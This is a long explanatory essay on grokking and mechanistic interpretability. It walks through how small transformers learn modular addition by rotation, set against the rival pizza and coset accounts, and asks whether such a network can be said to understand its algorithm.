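# Whether a neural network can understand an algorithm it discovered by itself

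## The question and the network it is asked about

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers that a training procedure tunes from examples, and much less on instructions a programmer wrote. In 2022 and 2023, researchers studied very small networks that had learned only a form of addition. Each network was trained on pairs of arbitrary symbols with the right answer for each pair. By the end of training, it added by placing the symbols around circles and combining rotations. People describe that method with sines, cosines and Fourier analysis (the mathematics of breaking a pattern into regular waves), but nobody had built those concepts into the network.

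Some writers think that such a network does, in some sense, understand what it found. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the case as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the same case as an especially clear example of a network coming to understand a structure, though it finds no sign of a general grasp of arithmetic. Judging these claims requires some detail about the task and the training, because the answer depends a good deal on what the network started with.

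### Addition that wraps round

Modular addition is ordinary addition except that the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, usually written p. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so two hours after 11 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. Only the numbers from 0 to 112 occur. Adding 1 to 112 gives 0, so the numbers form a circle, and adding b means moving b places around it.

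There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so the whole task fits in a finite table. A network could store each entry it receives, or it could compute every answer with a single procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, contrasts the table's p² entries (here p = 113) with the rule's one shared operation. Both solutions can be perfect on the training entries, but only the rule gives reason to expect correct answers on the rest.

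### Symbols without order or size

The network receives each number as a one-hot token, a row of 113 switches with only one switched on. Any two different tokens differ in exactly two switches, so the token for 55 is no closer to the token for 56 than to the token for 3, and no token is larger than another. If someone shuffled the labels on the switches before training, the network would face the same task.

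In *Grokking*, the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) describe their tokens as "discrete symbols with no internal structure", so the network can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it occurs. They point out that, for a prime p, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1 once the symbols are renamed. With p = 5, for example, renaming 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 4, 3 turns 2 + 3 = 1 (modulo 4) into 4 × 3 = 2 (modulo 5), and every other entry matches as well. A network therefore could not determine from the training data which of the two operations it was learning. Subtraction and division are related in the same way, and in the experiments they needed about the same amount of data.

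### Weights, gradient descent and weight decay

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. By multiplying and adding, the network turns the input tokens into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its output. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the version that most later discussion refers to. It is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design used in large language models. It takes input of the form "a b =" and turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Its main processing layer has 512 units.

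Training begins with a random split of the table. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, as the training set and kept the other 8,940 or so as a test set, used only to check whether the network has learned something general. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answers on the training set. For every weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The procedure changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats, in this experiment 40,000 times.

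Weight decay is a second, simpler adjustment that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In this experiment it removes a thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that the examples did nothing to maintain would lose half its size in about 700 steps. Weights stay large only if training on the examples keeps restoring them. A solution that gets the same answers with smaller weights therefore has an advantage, which affects the solution the network ends up with.

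### Grokking

Training accuracy and test accuracy normally improve more or less together, or test accuracy stalls while the network overfits, meaning it fits its training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Engineers usually stop training at that point. In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network was close to perfect on its training pairs within 1,000 steps. It showed very little success on the other pairs until 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect on them only near a million. The researchers named this late jump grokking.

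Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards found the effect by accident, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). They wanted to know how many sums a model needed to be trained on before it could add any two numbers, and they left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* reports more specifically that a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training. Nanda and colleagues later produced the effect on purpose, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

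The name "grokking" is a little unfortunate here because it seems to imply that the network understands what it has learned. Robert Heinlein coined "grok" in his science fiction to mean understanding something so completely that one becomes part of it. As a technical term, it describes the training and test accuracy curves and the gap between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the usual explanation as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one that does the same job more efficiently under weight decay.

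The delay isn't essential to the question either. According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, when the training set is large enough, the training and test losses fall sharply together. A network that learned this way would raise the same question about understanding.

### What people supplied and what they left out

The network discovered its method "by itself" only in a qualified sense. People chose the task and used the rule to produce every right answer, so the training data contained the rule's pattern, though no statement of it. They also chose the architecture, which can carry information about the task. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the symbol 55 enters through the same weights whether it comes first or second, so the design builds in that it is the same symbol in both places. The simpler network in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes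 Grokking* (2026) doesn't have this built in, because its input is two separate rows of 97 switches, each with its own weights. The transformer's design also implies the modulus, 113, without stating it, since there are 113 symbols to work with and 113 scores to produce.

People also added the pressure towards small weights, known as weight decay, and accounts conflict on how much it matters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* claims that without weight decay the network goes on memorising indefinitely, and cites Power and colleagues for this. Their appendix contradicts the claim, since the division run that took nearly a million steps used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting). They also mention an argument by Thilak and colleagues (2022)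 that a quirk of the training procedure can unintentionally have a similar effect. In one set of tests by Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most alternatives. The safest reading is that it helps a great deal, and that whether a network can do without it depends on the set-up.

Pressure and long training don't get a network beyond memorising unless the table has a pattern it can pick up. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the OpenAI networks never got beyond memorising within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

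The network still had to do without a great deal. It had no number line, no sign that 56 comes after 55, and no angles or circles. Some transformers use ready-made sine waves to mark the position of each symbol, but the one that Nanda and colleagues analysed had to learn its position markers, so they did not supply any trigonometry. It had no words and no worked steps to copy a method from. Nobody stated the rule, and according to Quanta Magazine, the OpenAI team never told their model what "modulo" meant.

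### Three questions in one

The question of whether a network understands an algorithm it discovered contains several questions. One is whether the network carries out the algorithm at all. This question is about implementation, the relation between a physical or numerical system and an abstract procedure, and measurements of the weights are directly relevant to it.

A pocket calculator carries out an algorithm for addition, but hardly anyone would say it understands that algorithm. So even if the network does add by rotation, more argument is needed to show that it understands what it is doing. People disagree about how much more. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that attributing understanding to an AI model is fundamentally making a claim about its internal organisation. On that view, finding the right mechanism would mostly settle the question. Someone who thinks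 understanding requires conscious experience could accept every measurement and still deny that the network understands.

The question about the observer is easier to overlook. Nanda and colleagues described the network in trigonometric terms because they knew trigonometry. Trigonometry is their interpretive framework, meaning the concepts and notation they use to state what the network does. If nobody had ever invented sines and cosines, the same training run would have produced the same weights and the same answers. Would it still have been true that the network added by rotation? If the network did understand its method, would that still have been true even though nobody could say what the method was? People need concepts to state these claims, but it doesn't follow that the claims are true only if someone has those concepts.

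In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend asking "Does S understand T?" and specifying the system S and the target T before answering. They describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance from a physical law, ignores air friction, and gets 76%. Two scientists could agree on these facts and still disagree about which program understands falling better, because one considers test performance at least part of understanding and the other treats it only as evidence of something inside the program.

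The system here is the trained network with its weights fixed. It does not include the training procedure that found those weights or the researchers who analysed them; otherwise the network would get credit for their understanding.

The target could be any of several things:

- the individual sums, such as 55 + 71 = 13
- the rule behind them, that adding means moving round a ring
- the algorithm by which the network gets its answers
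- trigonometry itself, the body of mathematics in which people write that algorithm down

Someone can understand one of these and not another. A child who can tell the time may understand why four hours after ten is two o'clock without knowing what her brain does to work it out. Trigonometry also covers triangles and tides, which never come up in the network's task. Even "the rule" is ambiguous, given the renaming result of Power and colleagues. Addition modulo 113 also has the same table as multiplication of the non-zero squares modulo 227, with the elements renamed, so whatever the network has learned can't be addition as opposed to multiplication.

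All this suggests starting with what the network computes, since it can't understand its own algorithm unless it has one. The next steps are to choose between rival descriptions that fit much the same measurements, and then to check that the chosen description belongs to the network and not only to the observer's notation. The judgement then turns to whether the network follows a rule or merely fits it. Philosophical accounts of understanding, some of which require language, other minds or consciousness, are worth bringing in only after that. Large language models and a game-playing system come last, because their insides are much harder to read.

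## Finding the algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses a procedure they call Fourier multiplication, also known as the clock algorithm. It replaces each number with an angle, adds the angles, and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. A person could do this with a scientific calculator. The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles, which don't simply add, so it needs some multiplication to get from the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b.

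### Working out 55 + 71

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 3.19 degrees apart. In radians, where a full turn is 2π, the number a is at the angle 2πa/p. The cosine of this angle gives the number's horizontal position, and the sine gives its vertical position. The algorithm also uses circles with the numbers in a different order. At frequency k, a is at the angle 2πka/p, so counting up by one moves k places around the circle instead of one.

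For 55 + 71 with p = 113, starting at k = 1, the steps are:

1. Turn a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and do the same for b. The number 55 sits at 175.2 degrees, with cosine −0.997 and sine 0.083. The number 71 sits at 226.2 degrees, with cosine −0.692 and sine −0.722.
2. Multiply each coordinate of a by each coordinate of b. The two cosines give 0.690 and the two sines give −0.060. The mixed products are −0.058 and 0.719.
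3. Combine the products using the angle-addition identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are about 0.75 and 0.66.
4. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
5. Repeat at several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

The coordinates 0.75 and 0.66 give the point at 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. The ordinary sum, 126, is one full turn plus 13 places, and a full turn leaves cosines and sines unchanged, so the network doesn't need a separate step for wrapping round.

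The network scores each candidate c using one more identity, cos(x − z) = cos x cos z + sin x sin z, where x is the angle of a + b and z is the angle of c. The cosine and sine of each candidate never change, so the network can store them as fixed output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles match, which happens only when c is the right answer. So 13 scores 1, and its neighbour 12 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998.

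### Why it takes several frequencies

The right answer does score highest at k = 1, but only by about 0.0015. Training turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the gap between two scores determines how much more likely one answer is than the other. To make 13 just ten times as likely as 12, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

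A different single frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, the number 8 lands 112 places round the circle, one place short of a full turn and so next to 0. The answers 8 places from the right one, 5 and 21, now score 0.998.

Each frequency scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one, but those wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores makes the right answer much easier to distinguish. The table gives the scores for four candidate answers at the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, weighting each frequency equally.

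| Frequency | 13 (right) | 12 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The neighbour 12 now scores far below 13. The next-highest scores belong to 29 and 110, each 16 places from 13, and are 2.41 lower than the score for 13. That margin is more than 1,500 times the margin at a single frequency. The waves all peak together at the right answer, which physicists call constructive interference, and partly cancel everywhere else. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, so its scores differ somewhat from these totals.

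### Evidence from the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* offers four lines of evidence, not all equally strong, that the network uses this algorithm. Such evidence is needed because the network could be solving the task in a different way, even though this algorithm also solves it.

The researchers first looked for regular waves in the table of weights that turns each symbol into its list of 128 numbers. They used a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. With 113 symbols there are 56 distinct frequencies, but only six were appreciably large, and one of those played no significant part later in the network. The other five, used in the example above, are the key frequencies. The researchers found the same regularity in the processing units and the final scores.

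Only a few waves are needed to describe these weights, which calls for an explanation because random weights contain all frequencies in roughly equal amounts. It would mean little that waves can describe the weights at all, since Fourier analysis can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves. Still, a network that represents its inputs as waves could combine them in many ways.

Nanda and colleagues also used the output weights to study how the network combines the cosines and sines of its inputs. They examined the combined map from the 512 units to the 113 scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, accounted for all of it except a remainder of under 0.55%. They then measured the activity of the units along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14, the best fit was 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. The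 angle-addition identity requires those two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of the angle for a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in activity.

I think this is good evidence that the angle of the sum is present in the units' activity, but it doesn't show how the angle got there.

The researchers then examined the network's individual parts. The transformer's attention layer takes a share of the list for a and a share of the list for b and passes them on. The shares vary with a and b, so this step multiplies one varying quantity by another. Two of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) form such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two mainly amplify the incoming waves.

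For 433 of the 512 processing units, a sum of such products at a single frequency explained over 85% of the unit's variation. The 44 units assigned to frequency 14 affected the scores almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

This is the weakest part of the case. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The researchers fitted products to the result but did not derive them from that operation. Also, 79 units fell short of the 85% standard. This leaves open other ways of combining the same waves, including the pizza algorithm, which the next section compares with this one.

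### Removing frequencies

The evidence so far consists of close resemblances, but a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, removing or replacing parts of the computation to see how the loss changed. The intact network had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

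Removing any one of the key frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Keeping only the part of the units' activity that lay along the ten directions halved the loss, and removing that part raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

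The improvements are small. The network was already answering correctly with a loss close to zero, so a 70% fall in loss means only that it became slightly more confident. The rise to 5.27 matters much more, because it shows that the network has no working backup method outside the key frequencies.

Ablating the final scores can't show how the earlier layers produced them. A more direct check was to replace the activity of the 433 well-fitted units with the fitted products. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change, so for practical purposes the products can substitute for what those units compute.

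The result also held in other networks. Four more runs from different random starting weights each learned to use three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run (one used 40, 44 and 53). According to Nanda and colleagues, every network they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some variation of the algorithm.

Some networks seem to match the algorithm less closely than others. A network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained 64% of the variation in its scores. For three networks trained with a fifth of their units switched off at random at each step, the formula explained between 71% and 74%.

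### How the mechanism forms during training

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could check earlier stages of training to find when the network began to depend on them. They defined two measures for this.

Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the key-frequency terms and a constant. If it is low, the rotation mechanism already works, whatever else the network contains. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network produces its training answers some other way, presumably from memory, because memorised answers should be spread thinly across all the frequencies and losing a few should hardly affect them.

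Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the main run into three phases:

- Memorization lasted for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation lasted until about pass 9,400. Training and test loss stayed flat, as if nothing was happening. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network's answers on the training pairs were coming to depend on the rotation mechanism.
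- Cleanup lasted until about pass 14,000. Weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, the weights shrank sharply, and test loss suddenly dropped.

Most of the mechanism was in place before test accuracy suddenly jumped, but the memorised answers were interfering with it. The jump is therefore a poor guide to when the network found its method, and "discovery" is a misleading word for this run if it suggests a single moment of insight.

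These measures only work in hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. The researchers say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. In all five runs, memorization ended by about pass 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

The same measures help explain what weight decay does. In a run without it, excluded loss never rose, which suggests the mechanism didn't form at all. The network also failed to grok when the researchers tried penalising the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. They speculate that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few units, whereas the Fourier method needs to spread it over many.

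### Weights written down from a formula

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) investigated why training produces waves by first writing down weights that solve the task, then checking whether training finds them.

The network is simpler than a transformer, with two layers and no attention. Each hidden unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the sum. Squaring lets the network multiply the two weights, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy.

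A unit with frequency k has the weight cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the first number and cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the second. Its output weight for candidate c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). The three φs are phases, fixed amounts by which each wave is shifted. After squaring, the product of the two input cosines splits into a wave that depends on a + b and another that depends on a − b. Multiplying by the output weight then gives several terms, one of which is proportional to

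cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phases in this term cancel, leaving the score from the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Every unit's wave then peaks at the right answer. The unwanted terms still have phases left over, but if those phases are random and there are many units, the terms roughly cancel one another.

Anyone can therefore fill in the weights without training, and the network's accuracy improves as it gets wider. Gromov then trained networks of the same design. Their weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than the formula needed, because training adjusted the phases to cancel better than random ones do. Plain gradient descent was enough, without weight decay or other regularisation.

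This strongly supports the wave description of the two-layer network, because the description predicts the weights as well as the answers. This evidence doesn't carry over directly to the transformer, which uses a handful of frequencies, while the formula uses all of them. Gromov also has no formula for modular multiplication, although the same network can learn it. That is a little surprising, because renaming the non-zero numbers turns multiplication into addition modulo p − 1.

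Gromov suggests that training finds these weights because, at some point, the only way left to reduce the training loss is to learn the right features. That's plausible, but it explains little about how random weights turn into waves.

### How random weights turn into waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed answer for a similar two-layer network, with 512 units and a modulus of 23. Most of the paper's experiments train the network on the whole table. This modulus has only 11 distinct frequencies, and a unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all of them.

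In this network both inputs pass through the same weights, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and Gromov's condition is simply that the output phase must be twice the input phase. Gromov and colleagues use an angle D to measure how far each frequency in each unit is from meeting this condition. While the weights are still small, the frequencies in a unit grow independently. Each frequency's wave has size α in the input weights and β in the output weights, where α grows at a rate of about 2pαβ cos D and β at about pα² cos D. Meanwhile, training pushes D towards zero.

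This creates a feedback loop, because a well-aligned wave grows faster and a larger wave aligns faster. A frequency that starts out slightly larger and better aligned than the others therefore outgrows them until it dominates the unit. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. It would explain why most units in the transformer respond to a single frequency, and it is consistent with different runs ending up with different key frequencies.

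Each unit on its own gives a noisy score, but if the units' phases are spread evenly, most of the noise cancels. He and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the remaining noise forms two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 55 + 71 with a modulus of 113, they would fall at 110 and 29 (by coincidence, the same two competing answers as before). The scores in the clean algorithm depend only on a + b − c and have no such peaks, so two networks can use the same waves but combine them slightly differently.

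One of their experiments also helps explain how such simple units can multiply. They trained a network whose units output zero for negative totals, as in the transformer, and then changed the units' response without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the units output the absolute value or square of the total, but when they output the total itself or its cube, it fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing among 23 answers would give. Accuracy evidently depends on the part of the response that treats positive and negative totals alike, as squaring does. This partly fills the gap that Nanda and colleagues left, at least for two-layer networks.

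The proofs cover a narrower case than the experiments. They assume squaring units, very small starting weights and training on the full table, and they concern the early part of training. I also don't see how they explain why the transformer ends up with only five frequencies. If each of its 512 units independently ended up with one of 56 frequencies, nearly all 56 should appear. The transformer's units all use the same lists of 128 numbers, so their frequencies may not be independent, but the proofs don't cover that design.

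### Whether the task's symmetry explains the circle

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) argue that weight decay can explain why a network ends up with a compact solution, but not why the solution takes the form of a circle. They think the circle arises because the network learns two laws of modular addition. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a + b = b + a, and neither does their grouping, so (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).

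They measured how much a network's predictions differed between the two sides of each law, in 20 training runs per task. Runs in which this difference fell below a certain level reliably reached perfect test accuracy, and runs that stayed above it did not. The circular arrangement usually became visible only afterwards. So they too divide training into three stages, which they call memorization, symmetry acquisition and geometric organization.

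The correlation is less informative than it looks, because any network that gets the whole table right must obey both laws. Hwang and Park have better evidence from an intervention. When they added a penalty for breaking the laws, networks reached perfect accuracy sooner, by a factor of up to 100 in some runs without weight decay. This suggests that the symmetries matter. But the penalty gives the training procedure true information about addition that isn't explicit in the examples, so we would expect it to help, and a network trained this way has discovered less by itself.

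Hwang and Park report that a network trained on 80% of the pairs generalised without weight decay, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not. The two results may be compatible. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with weight decay generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, so 80% is a much easier setting than the 30% used in their main run.

Hwang and Park derive the circle from the two laws using a mathematical result about continuous groups, which are continuous sets of points with a well-behaved form of addition. If such a set is one-dimensional and closes on itself, and its addition obeys both laws, it must have the structure of a circle. In a space with many dimensions, the circle can wind around as a closed helix, which combines several circles at different frequencies.

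This argument explains the shape, but it assumes a loop from the start by placing the numbers on a line from 0 to p and joining the ends. It doesn't show that training has to put the numbers on a continuous curve. A lookup table with all 12,769 entries correct would obey both laws without containing a circle. Something else has to favour the compact solution, and Hwang and Park attribute this to weight decay in the last of their three stages.

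## Choosing between rival descriptions of the same network

Nanda and colleagues described their network with cosines and sines, but they could have used other mathematics. Some alternatives only restate the same claims in different notation. Others make different claims about what the network does, and an experiment could show them to be false. A useful way to distinguish the two kinds is to ask whether any measurement would come out differently if one description were right and the other wrong.

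### Three notations for a rotation

Complex numbers are one alternative notation. A point with horizontal position x and vertical position y becomes the single number x + yi, where i² = −1. Multiplying two such numbers on the unit circle adds their angles. For 55 + 71 at frequency 1, (−0.997 + 0.083i) × (−0.692 − 0.722i) is 0.75 + 0.66i, the same point as before. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same four products, and i² = −1 produces the minus sign in the cosine identity.

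Rotation matrices give another description of the clock algorithm. A rotation matrix is a two-by-two grid of numbers that turns every point in the plane by a fixed angle. For the angle x, its top row is cos x and −sin x, and its bottom row is sin x and cos x. Multiplying the matrix for a by the matrix for b gives the matrix for a + b. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the whole algorithm can be rewritten with these matrices. To score a candidate c, the rewritten algorithm multiplies the matrix for a + b by the matrix that rotates back through c's angle, then adds the two numbers on the diagonal. The total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the earlier score, so the same candidate wins.

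Translating between these notations changes no prediction about the weights, the activity of the units or the answers, so no experiment could show that the network uses sines rather than complex numbers. Saying that the network "does trigonometry" is therefore a slight overstatement. The experiments support a claim about rotations, and trigonometry is one convenient way to write it down.

### The pizza algorithm

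*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also places the numbers on circles but performs a different computation from the clock. It averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.

Write x = 2πka/p for the angle of a and y = 2πkb/p for the angle of b. Two standard identities give the coordinates of the midpoint:

(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

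(sin x + sin y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at angle (x + y)/2. Its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|, which equals |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on the same line, some on each side of the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

The network still has to get from the line to the answer. In the simplest version it does so in three steps:

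1. Take the midpoint's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, ignoring their signs, and subtract the vertical from the horizontal. If t is half the angle of the sum, the result is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|).
2. Use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (the two never differ by more than about 0.17). Doubling t restores the full angle of the sum, so the result is roughly |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b)/p). Repeating the measurement with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine.
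3. Combine the two results with the stored cosine and sine of each candidate c, as the clock algorithm does.

The score for c is then approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The clock's score has the same formula without the first factor. The other algorithm never multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and its only non-linear operation is taking an absolute value. This is easy for units that output zero when their total is negative. One unit outputs v when v is positive, and another with reversed weights outputs −v when v is negative. Their sum is |v|.

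Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated version of these steps. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the extra factor in the score, whatever the exact circuit.

For 0 + 56 with p = 113 and k = 1, the number 56 sits at 178.4 degrees, almost exactly opposite 0. The two points are (1, 0) and (−0.9996, 0.0278), and their midpoint is (0.0002, 0.0139), which is nearly at the centre. The factor |cos(56π/113)| reduces the right answer's score to about 0.014, whereas the clock gives it a score of 1.

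The sum 28 + 28 has the same answer as 0 + 56, but its two points coincide, so their midpoint is on the circle and the factor is 1. The pizza algorithm gives 56 a score about 72 times higher for 28 + 28 than for 0 + 56, while the clock algorithm scores it equally for both. This difference is in the network's outputs, so a change of notation can't remove it.

A small factor shrinks all the candidates' scores together, so the right one can still score highest, but a slight disturbance is enough to change the order. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, the method fails completely for numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10.

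Other frequencies can make up for this. At k = 2, the number 56 lands 112 places round the circle, next to 0, and the factor for 0 + 56 returns to nearly 1. Zhong and colleagues found circles paired this way in a trained network, one with double the frequency of the other. The doubled circles contributed little to the final answers. The researchers suspect these circles formed early in training and weight decay later made them less important.

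### Tests that separate the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can vary how much weight it gives each of the two inputs. In the other, they held the attention constant, so it could only add the inputs in fixed proportions. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles, so a picture of those circles couldn't show which algorithm either network used.

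Researchers measured how much a small change to the point for a would alter a score, and compared that with the effect of changing the point for b. The effects should match if the network averages the two points, because averaging treats them alike. If it uses the clock method, the effects generally differ, because the clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. The researchers call the degree of match gradient symmetricity.

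Another measure, distance irrelevance, divides the typical variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b by the variation among all pairs. The ratio should be low in a pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score, and higher in a clock network.

They also deleted most of the information about the input points, keeping only the six largest components (enough for three circles), and measured accuracy again.

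| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with six components | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The pizza formula predicts failures of this kind. It also explained just over 99% of the variation in the scores that the network produced from one circle at a time, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

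The symmetry result is the least informative of these, because constant attention adds the inputs in fixed proportions, which makes near-symmetry likely whatever the network does afterwards. The pattern of failures and the 99% fit are much stronger evidence that the constant-attention network uses the pizza algorithm.

The case for calling the ordinary-attention network a clock is weaker, and much of it rests on evidence against the pizza. When one circle was isolated, the network's score for the right answer varied with a + b, which the clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles accurately but reads off the answer imprecisely.

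The researchers also trained networks with attention ranging from fully constant to fully ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to use the pizza method on some circles and the clock method on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict standard for circular input points, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% in deeper ones. In others, the points lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. So perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't establish that a network uses a clock, or even that it arranges its inputs in a circle.

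### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, where the difference between notation and fact is less obvious. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set, where how the steps are bracketed doesn't affect the result and every member has one that undoes it. In S5, the operation is doing one rearrangement and then another, and unlike in addition, the order matters. S6 is the corresponding group of the 720 rearrangements of six objects.

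Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained on such groups generalise the rotation-matrix method. Every group has sets of matrices, called representations, that multiply in the same way its members combine. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal. The total is largest when c is the right answer.

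Two representations mattered in the main S5 network, and together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One uses four-by-four matrices. The other uses a single number, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The input weights could have varied in 120 independent ways but used only 17, which matches the 16 entries of a four-by-four matrix plus the single number.

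In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the same set-up for S5 and S6 and concluded that the networks work differently. They think the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes built from a smaller group inside the larger one. One coset, for example, contains all the rearrangements that move the first object to the fifth place.

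To illustrate the proposed mechanism with cards, suppose the question is whether two shuffles in a row move the top card to fifth place. The first shuffle moves the top card to some place, m. The second moves the card in some place, n, to fifth. The top card ends up fifth exactly when m = n.

A single unit can test whether m = n without multiplying matrices. It gives the five possible values of m the weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and gives the values of n the same weights with opposite signs, so the two weights cancel only when m = n. A unit that outputs zero for negative totals misses half of the mismatches, but a second unit with all the signs reversed detects them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five cards.

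At the input and the output, much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about notation. For the four-by-four matrices, the diagonal adds up to the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. A candidate's matrix score is therefore the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. That number of matching objects is also a count of shared cosets. The entries of these matrices are weighted sums of yes-or-no facts about which object goes where.

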